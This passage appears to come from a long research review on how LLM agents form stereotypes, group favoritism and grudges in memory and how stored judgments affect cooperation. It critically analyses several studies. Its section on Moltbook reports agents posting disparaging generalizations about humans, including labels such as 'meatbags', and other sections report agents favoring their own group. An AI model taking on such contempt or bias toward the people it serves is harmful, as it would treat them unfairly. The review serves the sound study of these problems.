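The role index measures how much the scores concentrate in one category, and the group coefficient measures how much the workers agree with each other. One of the other two metrics measures how strongly judgments separate by competence, and the other measures how strongly they separate by warmth and competence together. Under the boss, the role index rose over the episodes and reached 1.1 around episode 16.

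Guo and Xu also had one model write an evaluation of each run from its logs, and a second model record from that evaluation whether stereotypes were present. For each of five model families, the second model recorded stereotypes in 99% to 100% of runs and strong stereotypes in 90% to 97%. It also recorded confirmation bias, the habit of reading new information as support for an existing belief, in 95% to 99%. Guo and Xu conclude that stereotypes emerge in such systems even from neutral starting conditions.

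### How much of this is chance?

An index built from the highest of several scores is never zero, because something always comes first. With four job categories, a perfectly even spread gives a role index of 0.35, and random scatter gives more. Guo and Xu do not state how many scores enter each index, and the number matters a great deal. If equal scores fell at random into four categories, the results would be as follows:

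| Number of scores | Average role index by chance | Share of runs above 0.6 by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.74 | 91% |
| 8 | 0.61 | 45% |
| 40 | 0.46 | about 2% |

The reported average is 0.79, and more than 75% of runs exceeded 0.6. Workers without any opinions would produce similar results if each index were based on four scores, but the same results would be strong evidence of stereotyping if each were based on forty.

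The other indices have a related weakness. The intensity index and the competence index can't be negative, so random errors in opposite directions don't cancel out when the researchers average over runs. The role index needs a comparison with shuffled data, in which each assessment keeps its wording but refers to a random worker, and the paper doesn't report one.

The study does include a control for inherited bias. When the researchers replaced the workers' numbers with descriptions of age, gender and appearance, some workers consistently got higher scores for certain jobs. For example, a 28-year-old man with glasses scored 0.52 for data scientist. With numbers, the scores were nearly uniform across all runs, although in a single run some pairs of worker and job scored 0.8 to 1.0. This shows that the numbers carried no stereotype, but not that stereotypes formed within each run, because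 random noise would also produce uneven scores in one run that average out over many.

The evaluating model adds little evidence. Its instructions covered how stereotypes developed in a run, so its report would probably discuss them whatever had happened, and the second model then looked for stereotypes in that report. It found no stereotype in 2% of the Claude runs with a boss, but to learn whether it can reliably recognize their absence, the researchers would have to test it on runs that contain none, such as runs in which the workers know that every task succeeds at the same rate. It also barely separated the two conditions that the indices distinguish, finding strong stereotypes in 96% of runs with a boss and 93% without, averaged over the five model families.

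The contrast between the boss and random assignment holds up better. Both conditions use the same formulas, so if they also have the same number of scores, chance inflates both equally and the difference remains. On the role index, the top category received about 65% of the total score under the boss and about 50% under random assignment. The costly-exploration account also predicts this difference. A boss who reads that person 3 succeeded at data science will assign person 3 more of it, just as the manager hired more Tufas. Random assignment keeps testing everyone at everything.

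Two other explanations are possible, though. The boss took over after the random phase, so the workers under the boss had longer histories. The boss also made the workers' records different. If person 3 has done ten data science tasks and person 4 has done none, colleagues who list data science as person 3's role are describing the division of labor correctly. They would be stereotyping only if they also expected person 4 to do worse at it. Researchers could check this by asking each worker to predict how a colleague would do at a job the colleague has never had.

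### The same hiring game with language models

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, provide the missing comparison with chance. They gave language models the hiring game from the human experiments, with 40 rounds, four invented groups and a 90% success rate for all. Each model played 30 times. Their stratification index is

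SI = H(even spread) − average over groups of H(the group's jobs)

where H is entropy in bits. With four types of job, the index is 0 if every group's hires divide evenly among the types and 2 if each group works in only one.

Random hiring gives a stratification score of 0.25, because forty choices seldom divide evenly. Human players reached 0.84, and the newest models in the study averaged 1.39. OpenAI's o3 scored 1.83, close to the maximum. The lowest score among these models was 0.89, for Qwen 2.5 72B when it reasoned before answering. All of these scores are clearly above chance, unlike those on the role index.

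A model could also score high on stratification because it always associates "Tufa" with doctors, or because it favors whichever group the prompt lists first. Wu and colleagues therefore measured how much a group's jobs differed from one run to the next. The average was 0.52 for the models and 0.47 for people, so most of the models seem to have learned a new pattern in each run. Claude Sonnet 4 answering without reasoning scored only 0.30, so part of its high stratification, 1.79, may come from the names or their order.

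Stronger models stratified more than their predecessors. Claude Sonnet 4's index, for instance, was more than eight times that of Claude 3 Haiku. Wu and colleagues suggest that better models draw more exact inferences from past outcomes and so stop exploring sooner. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, made little difference. A bonus for variety worked much better. It was

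bonus = 1 / (1 + earlier hires from that group for that type of job)

and it brought almost every model below the random level, with Gemini as the exception. Asking models to be fair helped much less. The success of the bonus fits the idea that the models stratified because nothing rewarded them for exploring.

Information about individuals also helped. In a version about resettling refugees, adding each person's education lowered the index by 0.59 on average, adding both age and education lowered it by 0.70, and adding hair color and tattoo shape lowered it by 0.42. None of these features affected success. The models may have relied less on ethnicity because they had other features to explain the outcomes with.

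These experiments measured whom the models hired, not what they thought of the groups. A model that repeats whatever worked last time would get the same score as one that had concluded that Wekis cannot be doctors. During the game, this difference doesn't matter to the groups that aren't hired. It matters for memory, because a reflection step would summarize the record in a sentence. The stereotype could end with the game if the model wrote "Tufas have done well as doctors, and I have not tried the others", but it could persist if the model wrote "Tufas make the best doctors".

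### Does a label create sides?

Agents in both the hiring game and the workplace learned from results. Psychologists have long used a simpler test, the minimal-group experiment, in which people divide money or points between a member of their own group and a member of another. People tend to favor their own group even though the groups are arbitrary.

In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 64 agents in two groups. Agents chose among 13 ways to divide points between two others, and giving one more meant giving the other less. The three sets of options differed in how much the other group lost for each point the agent's own group gained. In all three, agents' choices showed a statistically significant shift toward their own group. When the prompt described the other group as entirely human, the shift disappeared and the agents chose near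 the middle. Wang and colleagues think that models learn group bias from human writing, and that a separate norm about how to treat humans suppresses it.

The agent making the choice had nothing to lose by favoring its own side. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, shows how much this can matter. In this study, eight agents in two groups with names such as Circle and Square divided points among their peers for ten rounds. Each agent then made a series of separate one-off decisions about how to divide ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. In one version the agent could only give the points away, and in the other it could also keep them. Chen measured

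favoritism = points to own group's member − points to other group's member

and tested it with and without the group labels and with and without the history of the ten rounds.

When giving was free, labels without any history produced large favoritism, often between 6 and 9 points. Once the agents could keep points, the label's median effect fell from about 6 points to about 2 among the twelve OpenAI models that had shown a large effect. History then mattered more, adding about 3.5 to 8 points on 11 of 15 OpenAI models. Much of this effect carried over to strangers who had a familiar label but had taken no part in the game. With GPT-4.1 mini, for example, history added 3.77 points toward familiar agents and 3.49 toward strangers.

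To find out what the agents had taken from the history, Chen replaced it with scripted versions:

| What the agent saw in the scripted history | Favoritism across the 15 OpenAI models |
|---|---|
| Each group favored its own members | 1.1 to 9.0 |
| Everyone divided points evenly | 0.0 to 1.6 |
| The agent's own group favored the other group | −0.8 to −9.0 |

The agents mostly copied what they had seen, even when that meant favoring the other group. Chen concludes that they conform to a norm and have no fixed attachment to their group. For example, GPT-6 Astra divided the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies in live games, but showed 5.6 points of favoritism after a history in which each group favored its own. Astra had seemed impartial in the live games partly because its own even splits had created an even-handed history to copy.

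The size of these effects is less reliable than their direction. A plain-prose version of the prompt eliminated the history effect for GPT-4.1 mini, and Chen limits the claim of an effect under every wording to the nine stronger models. Two recent Claude models, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, divided points almost evenly in live games. After the scripted history of mutual favoritism, Sonnet favored its own group by 5.74 points and Opus by 0.83.

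None of these agents had a reflection step. Chen's agents read a plain log of about thirty events, such as who gave how many points to whom, with the group names attached. Group bias in language models therefore does not require reflection. A reflection step might make the bias last longer by keeping a sentence like "Circles look after their own" in memory after the log has left the prompt, but this experiment can't show whether it would.

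### When one member's conduct counts against the rest

Chen's study also includes a case similar to that of Ben and Cora. After the ten rounds, agents saw a member of their own group get caught cheating. On 14 of the 15 OpenAI models, the cheater's share fell to zero. But favoritism toward the other members changed by less than one point on 14 models, so the agents held the cheating against only the cheater. When a tournament winner shared the prize with the group, agents likewise treated the rest of the group much as before.

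The result was different when the group seemed to approve. In another script, two members of an agent's own group targeted it for five rounds while the others went along. On 12 of the 15 models, the agent then gave far less to members who had not taken part and mostly kept the points for itself. Its behavior recovered more when the rest of the group publicly reprimanded the two offenders than after an apology. For GPT-5.6 Terra, favoritism toward the group ended at 2.3 points with no response, 6.1 after an apology and 9.3 after a reprimand. The group's reaction was not the only difference between the two scripts, since the agent itself was the victim only in the second, but the effect of the reprimand suggests that the reaction mattered.

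Agents also had to choose between a member of their own group who had been stingy with them and an outsider who had been generous. With labels hidden, the 11 stronger models sided with the generous outsider, while the four smallest sided with their own group. Showing the labels shifted some mid-sized models, including GPT-4.1, toward their own group. A capable agent with a clear record of each individual therefore seems less likely to judge them by their group.

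This evidence suggests that Ada would hold Ben's broken agreements against him but not Cora, unless other grain sellers appeared to support him. However, the cheater in Chen's script belonged to the agent's own group, whereas Ben and Cora are outsiders to Ada. Chen's log also named the agent responsible for every act. If a reflection step had replaced "A3 cheated" with "some Squares cheat", the agent could not have limited its judgment to A3.

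### What agents write about humans

Outside the laboratory, the most widely shared category is probably "humans". Xu, Wu and Chang (2026), in *How Agents Represent Humans*, studied posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Their archive contained about 1.1 million posts and as many comments from 103,408 agents. They searched it for sentences that mentioned humans and were phrased as generalizations, such as "humans are" or "why do humans always". GPT-5.1 then labeled the 17,343 candidates that the search found in 14,729 posts.

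Of the sentences that GPT-5.1 classified as broad claims about humans, 5,248 were judgments of their competence, autonomy, friendliness or morality. Of these, 68.5% were about competence. Typical complaints were that humans are slow, forget things and can't check work at the speed of machines. The negative shares for the four qualities add up to about 73%. The paper also reports a negative rate of 40% to 46% over time, but this was probably calculated over a larger set that includes another 5,695 statements. Those mostly described humans without judging them, for example as having bodies or cultures.

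These figures do not show how common such views are among the agents. The candidates came from only about 1.4% of posts. The search was designed to find sentences of this kind and would have missed generalizations in other forms. Some of the claims are also fair comparisons. For example, people do review text more slowly than software produces it. Such a comparison becomes a stereotype, in the sense used here, when an agent applies it to a particular person whose work gives no reason for it.

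An agent may also write a post to suit a persona or to get replies, without saving the claim to memory or acting on it later. Xu and colleagues call their evidence observational and do not claim to show that one agent's view caused another's. They looked for signs of spread by tracking insulting biological labels for humans, such as "meatbags". Of 36 posts that used one and received comments, 11 had a comment that repeated the same kind of label, and in 5 cases the commenter had not used one before. That could be the start of a shared stereotype, or the commenters may have just echoed the posts. To tell which, researchers would need the commenters' stored memories from before and after the exchange, and a record of how those agents later treated the people they worked for.

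## What stored judgments do to later cooperation

Ada may stop cooperating with Ben because her memory contains the sentence "Ben is untrustworthy", or because he broke two agreements. No published experiment seems to separate these causes by giving agents the same events and letting only some of them write a judgment. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, some agents played without a reflection module, but once agents choose differently, their partners respond differently, so the agents no longer experience the same events.

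*Explicit Trait Inference for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Abdurahman, Ishii and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to isolating the effect of a stored judgment, because it added or removed a written judgment while a script controlled the partner. *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026) studied agents that wrote notes on each other, but did not vary the notes. Two studies mentioned earlier help with other parts of the question. The table ranks all four by how nearly they isolate that effect.

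| Study | What agents store about others | What the researchers varied | What they measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdurahman and colleagues | Ratings with written evidence | Whether the agent writes them | How often it makes the best-paying choice |
| Chu and colleagues | Numerical statistics | Whether they carry over to new tasks | Whom agents consult, and accuracy |
| Ellawela | Written notes | Nothing, in the main result | Places on teams |
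| Liu and colleagues | Raw record of moves | Its length and content | Cooperation rate |

### Adding a written profile

In Abdurahman and colleagues' method, the model writes a profile of its partner after every round. It rates the partner from 1 to 7 on eight traits and summarizes the evidence for each rating. Four traits, such as trustworthiness, describe warmth, and four, such as reliability, describe competence. The program adds the latest profile to the prompt for the next decision. Agents in the comparison group also see the game's history and must reason about it before they choose, but they write no profile.

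The agents ran on a small model, Qwen3-8B, and played 50 rounds against a scripted partner. Whatever the agent did, the partner chose to cooperate with one fixed probability (its warmth) and managed to carry out its choice with another (its competence). Agents with and without profiles therefore faced partners that behaved alike, which is close to giving them the same events.

The profiles helped in both of the games tested. In the Stag Hunt, a player can hunt a hare, which always pays 2 points, or a stag, which pays 5 but only if the partner also hunts it and succeeds. Agents with profiles fell 15% short of the best possible total, compared with 65% for those without. In a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the shortfall was 78% with profiles and 135% without. (It can exceed 100% because the payoffs in that game are losses.)

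This does not mean that the agents cooperated more. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the payoffs printed in the paper give the agent the following points per round:

| Partner | Agent cooperates | Agent defects | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and cooperative | −0.5 | 0 | Defect |
| Competent and uncooperative | −10 | −2 | Defect |
| Incompetent, cooperative or not | −0.5 | −5 | Cooperate |

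The partner's willingness to cooperate doesn't affect the best choice. The agent should defect against any competent partner, because the script never retaliates. This also holds in the noisier versions of the game, where the script cooperated and succeeded either 15% or 85% of the time. An agent that correctly judged Ben reliable would do best by cheating him. Better choices in this game suggest that the profiles helped agents respond to competence, but agents could even have made those choices while cooperating less.

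Warmth does matter in the Stag Hunt, where choosing the stag is better only if the partner is both cooperative and competent. The agents' choices scored 0.75 on F1 (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) with profiles and 0.20 without. A written judgment can therefore help an agent cooperate with the right partners, although the paper gives no overall cooperation rate for either group.

Some of the improvement may have come from the extra model call, the trait definitions and the instruction to use the profiles to coordinate better, which only agents with profiles received. A second set of experiments partly addresses this by varying which model wrote the profiles. In Werewolf, a game in which villagers try to identify hidden enemies, villagers running on GPT-4o-mini won 26% of games without profiles, 32% with profiles they wrote themselves and 44% with profiles that Qwen wrote. Qwen's ratings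 distinguished more sharply between players, so the content of a profile seems to matter. The paper marks both increases as statistically significant, but with 100 games in each condition, only the increase from 26% to 44% is clearly larger than chance would explain.

Other tasks fit this pattern less well. When Qwen agents wrote a research proposal together, they did better with GPT-4o-mini's profiles than with their own. In a bargaining task, GPT-4o-mini agents coordinated worse with profiles from either model than with none.

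In Werewolf, villagers were also more likely to vote out players with high ratings for maliciousness and less likely to vote out those with high ratings for trustworthiness. Stored judgments may have steered these votes, but suspicious remarks could also have caused both the ratings and the votes, without the ratings affecting the votes.

### Judgments without their evidence

In another experiment, Abdurahman and colleagues separated the judgment from the events behind it. An agent played 25 rounds against a script, and the model wrote a profile of the script. The agent then played a new game against a script with the same traits. It had the profile, which stayed fixed, and could see the new rounds as they happened, but it had no record of the first game. It performed about as well as agents that updated their profiles after every round, and it did better at the start, since a new profile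 often took around 25 rounds to become accurate.

Agents could also use a partner's profile from the Stag Hunt in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the cooperative action and the payoffs are different. Transfer in the other direction was weaker. Agents in the Stag Hunt recognized cooperative partners with an F1 of 0.59 using profiles from the Prisoner's Dilemma, compared with 0.77 using profiles written during the game and 0.52 using no profile.

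A judgment can therefore keep influencing an agent after the events behind it have left the agent's memory. This helps designers because a profile takes up much less space than a record of 25 rounds of play. But Ada could then act on "Ben is untrustworthy" with nothing left in memory to check it against.

The partners in these two experiments kept their traits, so the frozen profiles never became outdated. A third experiment is closer to Ben's case. Halfway through a 50-round game, the script's traits changed, for instance from cooperative to uncooperative, and the agents kept updating their profiles. The researchers then measured how well agents recognized the new traits:

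| Game and trait | F1 without profiles | F1 with profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, competence | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Stag Hunt, competence | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Stag Hunt, cooperation | 0.46 | 0.45 |

In the Stag Hunt, agents with profiles were worse than agents without them at noticing a change in their partner's competence, and they made worse choices after the change. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, profiles still helped when the partner changed, though less than when the partner stayed the same.

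The prompt's instruction to focus on dominant patterns instead of isolated events probably contributed to this inertia. An agent that followed it literally by counting rounds would never change its judgment in this test, because the new behavior starts after round 25, too late to occur in more rounds than the old behavior.

It is less clear that the inertia would produce grudges. In the transcripts, the researchers found agents that kept proposing cooperation for several rounds after a partner stopped cooperating, which is misplaced trust. The published figures combine partners that became more cooperative with partners that became less so, so they don't show whether distrust lasts longer than trust. The researchers also didn't run the harder test of using a frozen profile with a partner that had changed.

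### Reputation in a game of hidden roles

Ellawela's agents wrote free-form notes, which resemble Ada's sentence more than ratings do. Five GPT-5.1 agents played 50 games of *The Resistance: Avalon*. Each game has three good players and two evil ones, who know each other. A leader proposes a team for each mission, and everyone votes on it. The evil players try to sabotage missions, and the good players try to keep them off the teams. After each game, the program reveals the roles, and each agent writes a brief observation about every other player. In later games, the agents see the observations they have accumulated.

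To measure reputation, Ellawela counted favorable words such as "trustworthy", "reliable" and "straightforward" in the notes up to game 20. Alice had 76 and Diana 63, while Bob had 42 and Eve 29. Over the remaining 30 games, Alice and Diana received 150 places on approved teams, 45.6% more than the 103 that Bob and Eve received. The difference was still 38% without the places that leaders gave themselves. The agents also cited past behavior 105 times in their discussions.

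The program assigned roles at random for every game, so a player's reputation gave no information about its current side. An ordinary good player knows that two of the other four are evil, so before play begins each is as likely to be evil as good, however favorable the notes. If reputation caused the extra places, the agents were applying a judgment where it no longer held, as Ada would if she judged Ben by the shortage after it had ended.

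The notes could still help in a less direct way. If Bob is straightforward only when he is good, a change in his manner is a clue. In the notes, the word "straightforward" describes Bob 27 times when he was good and never when he was evil. But the agents wrote these notes after learning his role, so they may have fitted their descriptions to it.

This also makes the measure of reputation less reliable, because a player who happened to draw good roles in the early games would collect more favorable words. If Alice and Diana also happened to draw good roles more often from game 21 on, they may have earned their places through their conduct in those games. Each player kept the same name throughout, so a preference by the model for certain names could also explain the result. The finding is a correlation, and Ellawela did not run the obvious check of swapping the notes so that Alice's history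 appeared under Eve's name.

By game 35, some agents were warning each other about relying on the past. Bob objected that doing so "can be a trap" if a trusted player had become evil, and Eve suggested avoiding the usual pairs. Ellawela reports that such caution became standard practice, but the figures for team places cover games 21 to 50 as a whole, so they do not show whether leaders followed this advice.

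Ellawela also compared agents with and without memory in 120 other games, with 5 to 10 players. The evil side won 40 of the 60 games with memory and 48 of the 60 without it. Memory may have helped the good side, but the difference could be due to chance, and there was no difference in the five-player games. The agents without memory had neither the notes nor any record of earlier games, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of stored judgments from the effect of knowing what happened in those games.

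### When the memory is numerical

Chu and colleagues varied the memory directly, though their agents answered questions together and faced no social dilemma. Each of six agents had one passage. Two of the passages contained the evidence, and the agents did not know who had them. In each of three rounds, every agent read one answer from the previous round and revised its own. A program chose which agent's answer to read, based mainly on how well earlier consultations had scored against the correct answers. After 40 questions, the researchers either kept or erased the statistics on past consultations, then ran another 40 questions.

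Agents with the saved statistics more often consulted another agent that had evidence. The increase was 4.9 percentage points for Qwen3-32B and 4.1 for Gemma-4-31B. The accuracy of their final answers did not detectably change. The estimated effect was −1.3 points for Qwen (95% interval −3.2 to +0.6) and +0.2 for Gemma (−0.6 to +1.0).

One likely reason is that agents made little use of better advice. Qwen agents with saved statistics read an answer better than their own 20.9% of the time, compared with 18.7% for those without. But when the other agent's answer differed from their own, they were no more likely to adopt it than agents without saved statistics. A memory can thus improve an agent's choice of partners without improving the result.

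In a follow-up with the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, the researchers moved the evidence to two agents whose passages had been useless. The saved statistics now pointed to the wrong peers, much as Ada's sentence misleads her once the shortage is over. Having these statistics lowered accuracy by 1.5 points (interval 0.2 to 2.8), compared with 0.1 points when the evidence stayed where it was. The researchers had planned to compare these two effects and estimated the difference at −1.4 points (interval −3.5 to +0.7), so the study does not establish that outdated memory did harm. After the move, agents with saved statistics reread their own answers 5 points more often than agents without them, instead of consulting another agent.

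A language model may use such statistics less well than the program did. During the first 40 questions, the researchers also tried showing the model each peer's record and letting it choose whom to consult. They used entropy to measure how evenly it spread its choices. An agent that chose every peer equally often would score 1.79. Qwen scored 0.47 and Gemma 0.03, while the program scored 1.66 and 1.73. Gemma agents consulted the same peer almost every time. Qwen's answers were also less accurate than when it chose peers at random.

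### Cooperation can collapse without a written judgment

A drop in cooperation among agents that reflect is weak evidence against reflection if raw records lower cooperation on their own. In a study by Liu and colleagues, agents saw only raw records. Copies of one model played together for up to 500 rounds and could see between 0 and 80 past rounds. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1% of the time when it could see two past rounds, but only 20.6% of the time when it could see 80.

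A record of only five rounds was enough to lower GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation rate to 36.2%. But that model was an exception in this game. Five of the other six models cooperated almost without fail whenever they could see at least one past round, and the sixth, Mistral-7B, had a rate that fell only from 96.9% with two rounds to 85.3% with 80. Large drops were more common in the other three games. Liu and colleagues count 18 combinations of model and game in which cooperation declined. The declines range from a drop from 92.7% to 7.3% (GPT-OSS-120B in the Trust Game) to one from 37.8% to 34.8% (Mistral-7B in the same game).

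In the researchers' version of the Trust Game, each player earns 10 points if both cooperate and 4 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator earns 20. Two players experienced the same events, but one could see the last two rounds and the other the last 80. In all five models tested, the player with the longer memory cooperated less often, by 10 to 28 percentage points. With Llama-4-Scout, it cooperated 4.2% of the time and its partner 32.3%.

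Liu and colleagues call the player with the longer memory a "grudge-holder". That player may have held only a justified warning, in the sense used here, rather than a grudge, because its partner was still defecting about two-thirds of the time. Results with three players were also less consistent. In a game where players contribute to a common fund, Llama-4-Scout groups that mixed long and short memories cooperated about 90% of the time, more than groups whose players all had short memories (82.6%) or all had long ones (45.8%).

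### Replacing the record

To find out whether the length or the content of the record did the damage, the researchers replaced most of it with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. The table gives cooperation rates in the Trust Game:

| Model | 80 real rounds | 2 real rounds | 78 invented rounds and 2 real ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.5% | 51.2% | 84.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.4% | 28.7% | 36.3% |
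| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.9% | 50.8% | 97.4% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 2.2% | 45.0% | 87.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.8% | 37.8% | 45.4% |

The first and last columns have the same number of rounds, so length cannot explain the difference. Agents also cooperated more when their record included the invented history than when it contained only the two real rounds. They seem to have followed whatever pattern the record contained, as Chen's agents did when they saw scripted histories. The benefit shrank as real rounds replaced invented ones, and with 40 of each, no model cooperated more than 32% of the time.

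In another game, Liu and colleagues compared an invented history of full cooperation with one that mixed full cooperation and extreme defection. With two real rounds at the end, the mixed history lowered GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation from 41.8% to 3.1%. The two Llama models cooperated almost fully with both histories.

These results show that Ada could stop cooperating with Ben without writing a judgment. They also suggest that records and judgments would affect cooperation differently later on. Once Ben has kept eight agreements, they make up most of his record, so an agent that follows the pattern in the record should start to cooperate again. The stored sentence "Ben is untrustworthy" would not reflect those deliveries. Liu and colleagues did not test this recovery, because their agents played against copies of themselves, and each defection added another bad round for both to see.

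### Storing the record or interpreting it

Liu and colleagues required their agents to reason in writing before every move, so the agents interpreted the record. When the researchers asked for the move alone, cooperation often declined less. With 80 rounds of history in the Trust Game, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100% of the time without written reasoning and 6.9% with it.

That difference is the largest in the study, and the researchers chose it by looking for the game in which reasoning harmed each model most. For GPT-OSS-120B, the largest difference was 5 points. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where GPT-OSS-20B had collapsed, reasoning made almost no difference with 80 rounds of history. The model earned an average of 117 points without reasoning and 114 with it, while full cooperation would have paid 200. Gemma-3-12B did better with reasoning in the Trust Game. Its average payoff, with early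 rounds weighted more heavily, was 6.3 with reasoning and 4.1 without it, and constant mutual defection would have paid 4. Interpretation therefore causes some of the harm, but only in some models and games.

As histories grew from 2 to 80 rounds, words such as "trust" and "mutual" became rarer in the agents' reasoning, by 57% for GPT-OSS-20B. Words such as "betray" and "risk" stayed about as common, so the reasoning did not become more suspicious. Long records could make agents think less about what they could gain together. The drop could also be a result of the collapse in cooperation, because two agents that always defect have little cooperation to write about.

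Liu and colleagues tried to change how a model interprets its history by training Mistral-7B on 1,751 pieces of reasoning about long-term consequences, all from the common-fund game. With 80 rounds of history, cooperation rose from 50.3% to 99.9% in that game and from 34.8% to 100% in the Trust Game, which was not part of the training. But 98% of the reasoning selected for this style ended in a decision to cooperate, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate. The trained agents also played only against copies of themselves. Always cooperating works well in that setting, but an agent that did so would lose points every time its partner acted as Ben did during the shortage.

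A reflection step stores the agent's interpretation. If Ada's model reasons harshly about Ben before a trade and the program discards that reasoning, the model starts the next trade from the record. If the model writes the same judgment in a reflection, that judgment can enter the prompt for every later trade, which is more likely because reflections have an advantage in retrieval. None of these studies compared saved with discarded reasoning, so it is unknown how much harm comes from saving a harsh interpretation that the model might have produced again anyway.

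### Beliefs and actions

A stored judgment affects cooperation only if the agent acts on it, and models do not always act on what they can report. Abdurahman and colleagues asked their agents in every round whether the partner was cooperative and whether it was competent. They used the same history and prompt as for the agent's move. The F1 scores in the Stag Hunt were as follows:

| | Recognizing competence | Recognizing cooperation | Choosing the best move |
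|---|---|---|---|
| Without profiles | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| With profiles | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

Agents without profiles could usually tell whether a partner was competent, but they seldom made the best move. This may be partly because they could not tell whether the partner was cooperative. Hunting the stag is worthwhile only with a partner that is both competent and cooperative, and these agents scored 0.52 on judging cooperation, about what they would get by flipping a coin. Profiles improved both the agents' beliefs about cooperation and their choices, but the choices improved more. Writing the judgment down may therefore have helped agents use it as well as form it. This remains uncertain because F1 scores for different questions are not strictly comparable.

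An agent can also notice bad conduct and cooperate anyway. In tests by Liu and colleagues with 80 rounds of history, some models cooperated at high rates even though up to about 90% of their reasoning mentioned defection. Ada could likewise repeat that Ben is untrustworthy and still decide to deliver because a long partnership is worth the risk.

Neither the contents of an agent's memory nor a measure of its beliefs, such as Bayesian coherence, is enough to predict whether it will cooperate. An agent may store a harsh judgment of another agent that doesn't affect its choices, or a mild one that changes them a great deal.

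### Deleting one sentence

The most direct way to measure how a sentence in an agent's memory affects its behavior is to delete the sentence and see what changes. When Zhang and colleagues deleted one misleading entry from a shopping agent's memory, its success rate rose. Researchers could also delete an agent's stored judgment about a partner and measure whether its cooperation with that partner changes.

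In Ada's case, they could make four copies of her memory after the tenth trade. All four would include the eight agreements that Ben kept. One copy would also contain the records of the two broken agreements and the sentence "Ben is untrustworthy". The second would contain only the records of the broken agreements, the third only the sentence, and the fourth neither. If C is the cooperation rate in the eleventh trade, then

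effect of the sentence = C(records and sentence) − C(records only)

effect of the records = C(records only) − C(neither)

Suppose Ada cooperates 20% of the time with the records and the sentence, 70% with only the records, and 80% with neither. The sentence then lowers cooperation by 50 percentage points and the records lower it by 10, which would support the claim that judgments affect cooperation more than the events do. Testing the copy with only the sentence would show whether the judgment still affects cooperation without its evidence, as the frozen profiles did.

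A deletion also frees space in the prompt, which the next memory in the ranking may fill. To avoid measuring that memory's effect, the researchers should replace each deleted item with a neutral one of about the same length, such as "Ben sells grain", and keep the other retrieved memories the same. Because models vary from run to run, they would also need roughly 95 runs per copy to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between cooperation rates of 40% and 60%.

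The eleventh trade would show how much the sentence affects Ada's cooperation, but not whether it is a grudge. To test that, the researchers would need to continue the game with two scripted versions of Ben, one that always delivers and one that starts cheating again, and see whether the sentence keeps lowering her cooperation with both.

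## Ways to keep judgments open to revision

Ada's sentence about Ben can go wrong when her model writes it, when her program stores it, or when new evidence arrives. Developers have proposed remedies for each stage, but most have tested them on agents working alone on household chores, puzzles or questions. Those tests show whether a remedy improves memory in general, but its effect on a belief about a partner usually has to be inferred.

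### Citing the evidence

The simplest rule is that an agent must cite the events behind every judgment. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* calls this reflection grounding. In its example, an agent may call an outside service unreliable only if it can cite three specific failures. A human operator could then check those failures.

The rule does not prevent selective citation. Suppose a partner keeps 95% of its agreements and Ada has traded with it 100 times. There is about an 88% chance that her records contain at least three broken agreements, so she could probably support "this partner is unreliable" with three accurate citations. In the tenth round, she could likewise support her sentence about Ben by citing his two broken agreements. According to the survey, cited evidence may be unrepresentative. A stricter rule would have the program count all of Ada's trades with Ben and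 print the totals, eight kept and two broken, next to the judgment. The totals would appear even if the model did not use them in forming its judgment.

*Honest Lying* tested a form of citation on the 16 household tasks in which agents had kept writing near-copies of the same wrong note. A new prompt made the agent quote a failed action and the environment's response, explain the failure in one sentence, and write a plan that named exact objects. With this prompt, the agent completed two of the 16 tasks within ten attempts. It completed the same two with no memory, so citation seems to have stopped the notes from doing harm without making them useful.

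### Extracting failures by program

The same researchers also tried having a program do part of the diagnosis instead of the model. The program searched the log of each failed attempt for actions that had produced the response "Nothing happens" and for actions the agent had repeated. It listed them in the reflection prompt, below the task description, so the model started from a record of what had failed.

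The share of reflections that named the right object rose from 0% to 86%, and the average repetition rate fell from 0.64 to 0.10. But the agent completed only 3 of the 16 tasks, one more than without a memory, and that difference could easily be chance. In the additional task, the agent had been following a search plan from a different room layout, and it succeeded once the prompt showed which action had failed. The rise in correct mentions is also less impressive because the new prompt restated the task, which names the object.

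The researchers repeated the test on four programming problems, with the failing test and the error type as the extracted evidence. The agent solved two of the four both before and after the change, gaining one and losing one. All 18 new reflections mentioned the error type. The paper reports that the average repetition rate fell from 0.59 to 0.44, but the whole decline comes from two problems that the agent now solved on the first attempt, which scored zero because it wrote no reflections on them. On the two problems where it did reflect, the rate rose from 0.50 to 0.75 and from 0.50 to 1.00, so an agent can evidently cite the error type every time and still write the same note.

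In Ada's market, a program could easily record that Ben promised ten sacks and delivered none. The reason he failed to deliver is harder to extract because it is not in the delivery record. The program could detect a shortage only if it also logged whether other grain sellers had failed to deliver that week.

### Keeping the original records

If the program keeps the records of Ben's trades, Ada can correct a bad sentence later. Zhang and colleagues tested how much keeping raw records matters in puzzle experiments with three memory actions: retain a raw example, delete an entry, or consolidate examples into a written lesson. One group of agents had to consolidate in every round and could not carry raw examples forward. Another group could use any of the three actions, and a third could only retain or delete.

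Agents that could choose whether to consolidate were about twice as accurate as agents forced to consolidate. They did about as well as agents that could not consolidate at all, partly because they mostly kept raw examples. The experiment shows that forced rewriting does harm, but it is weaker evidence on whether an occasional, well-timed summary would help. Zhang and colleagues recommend treating raw records as evidence and consolidating only at chosen moments.

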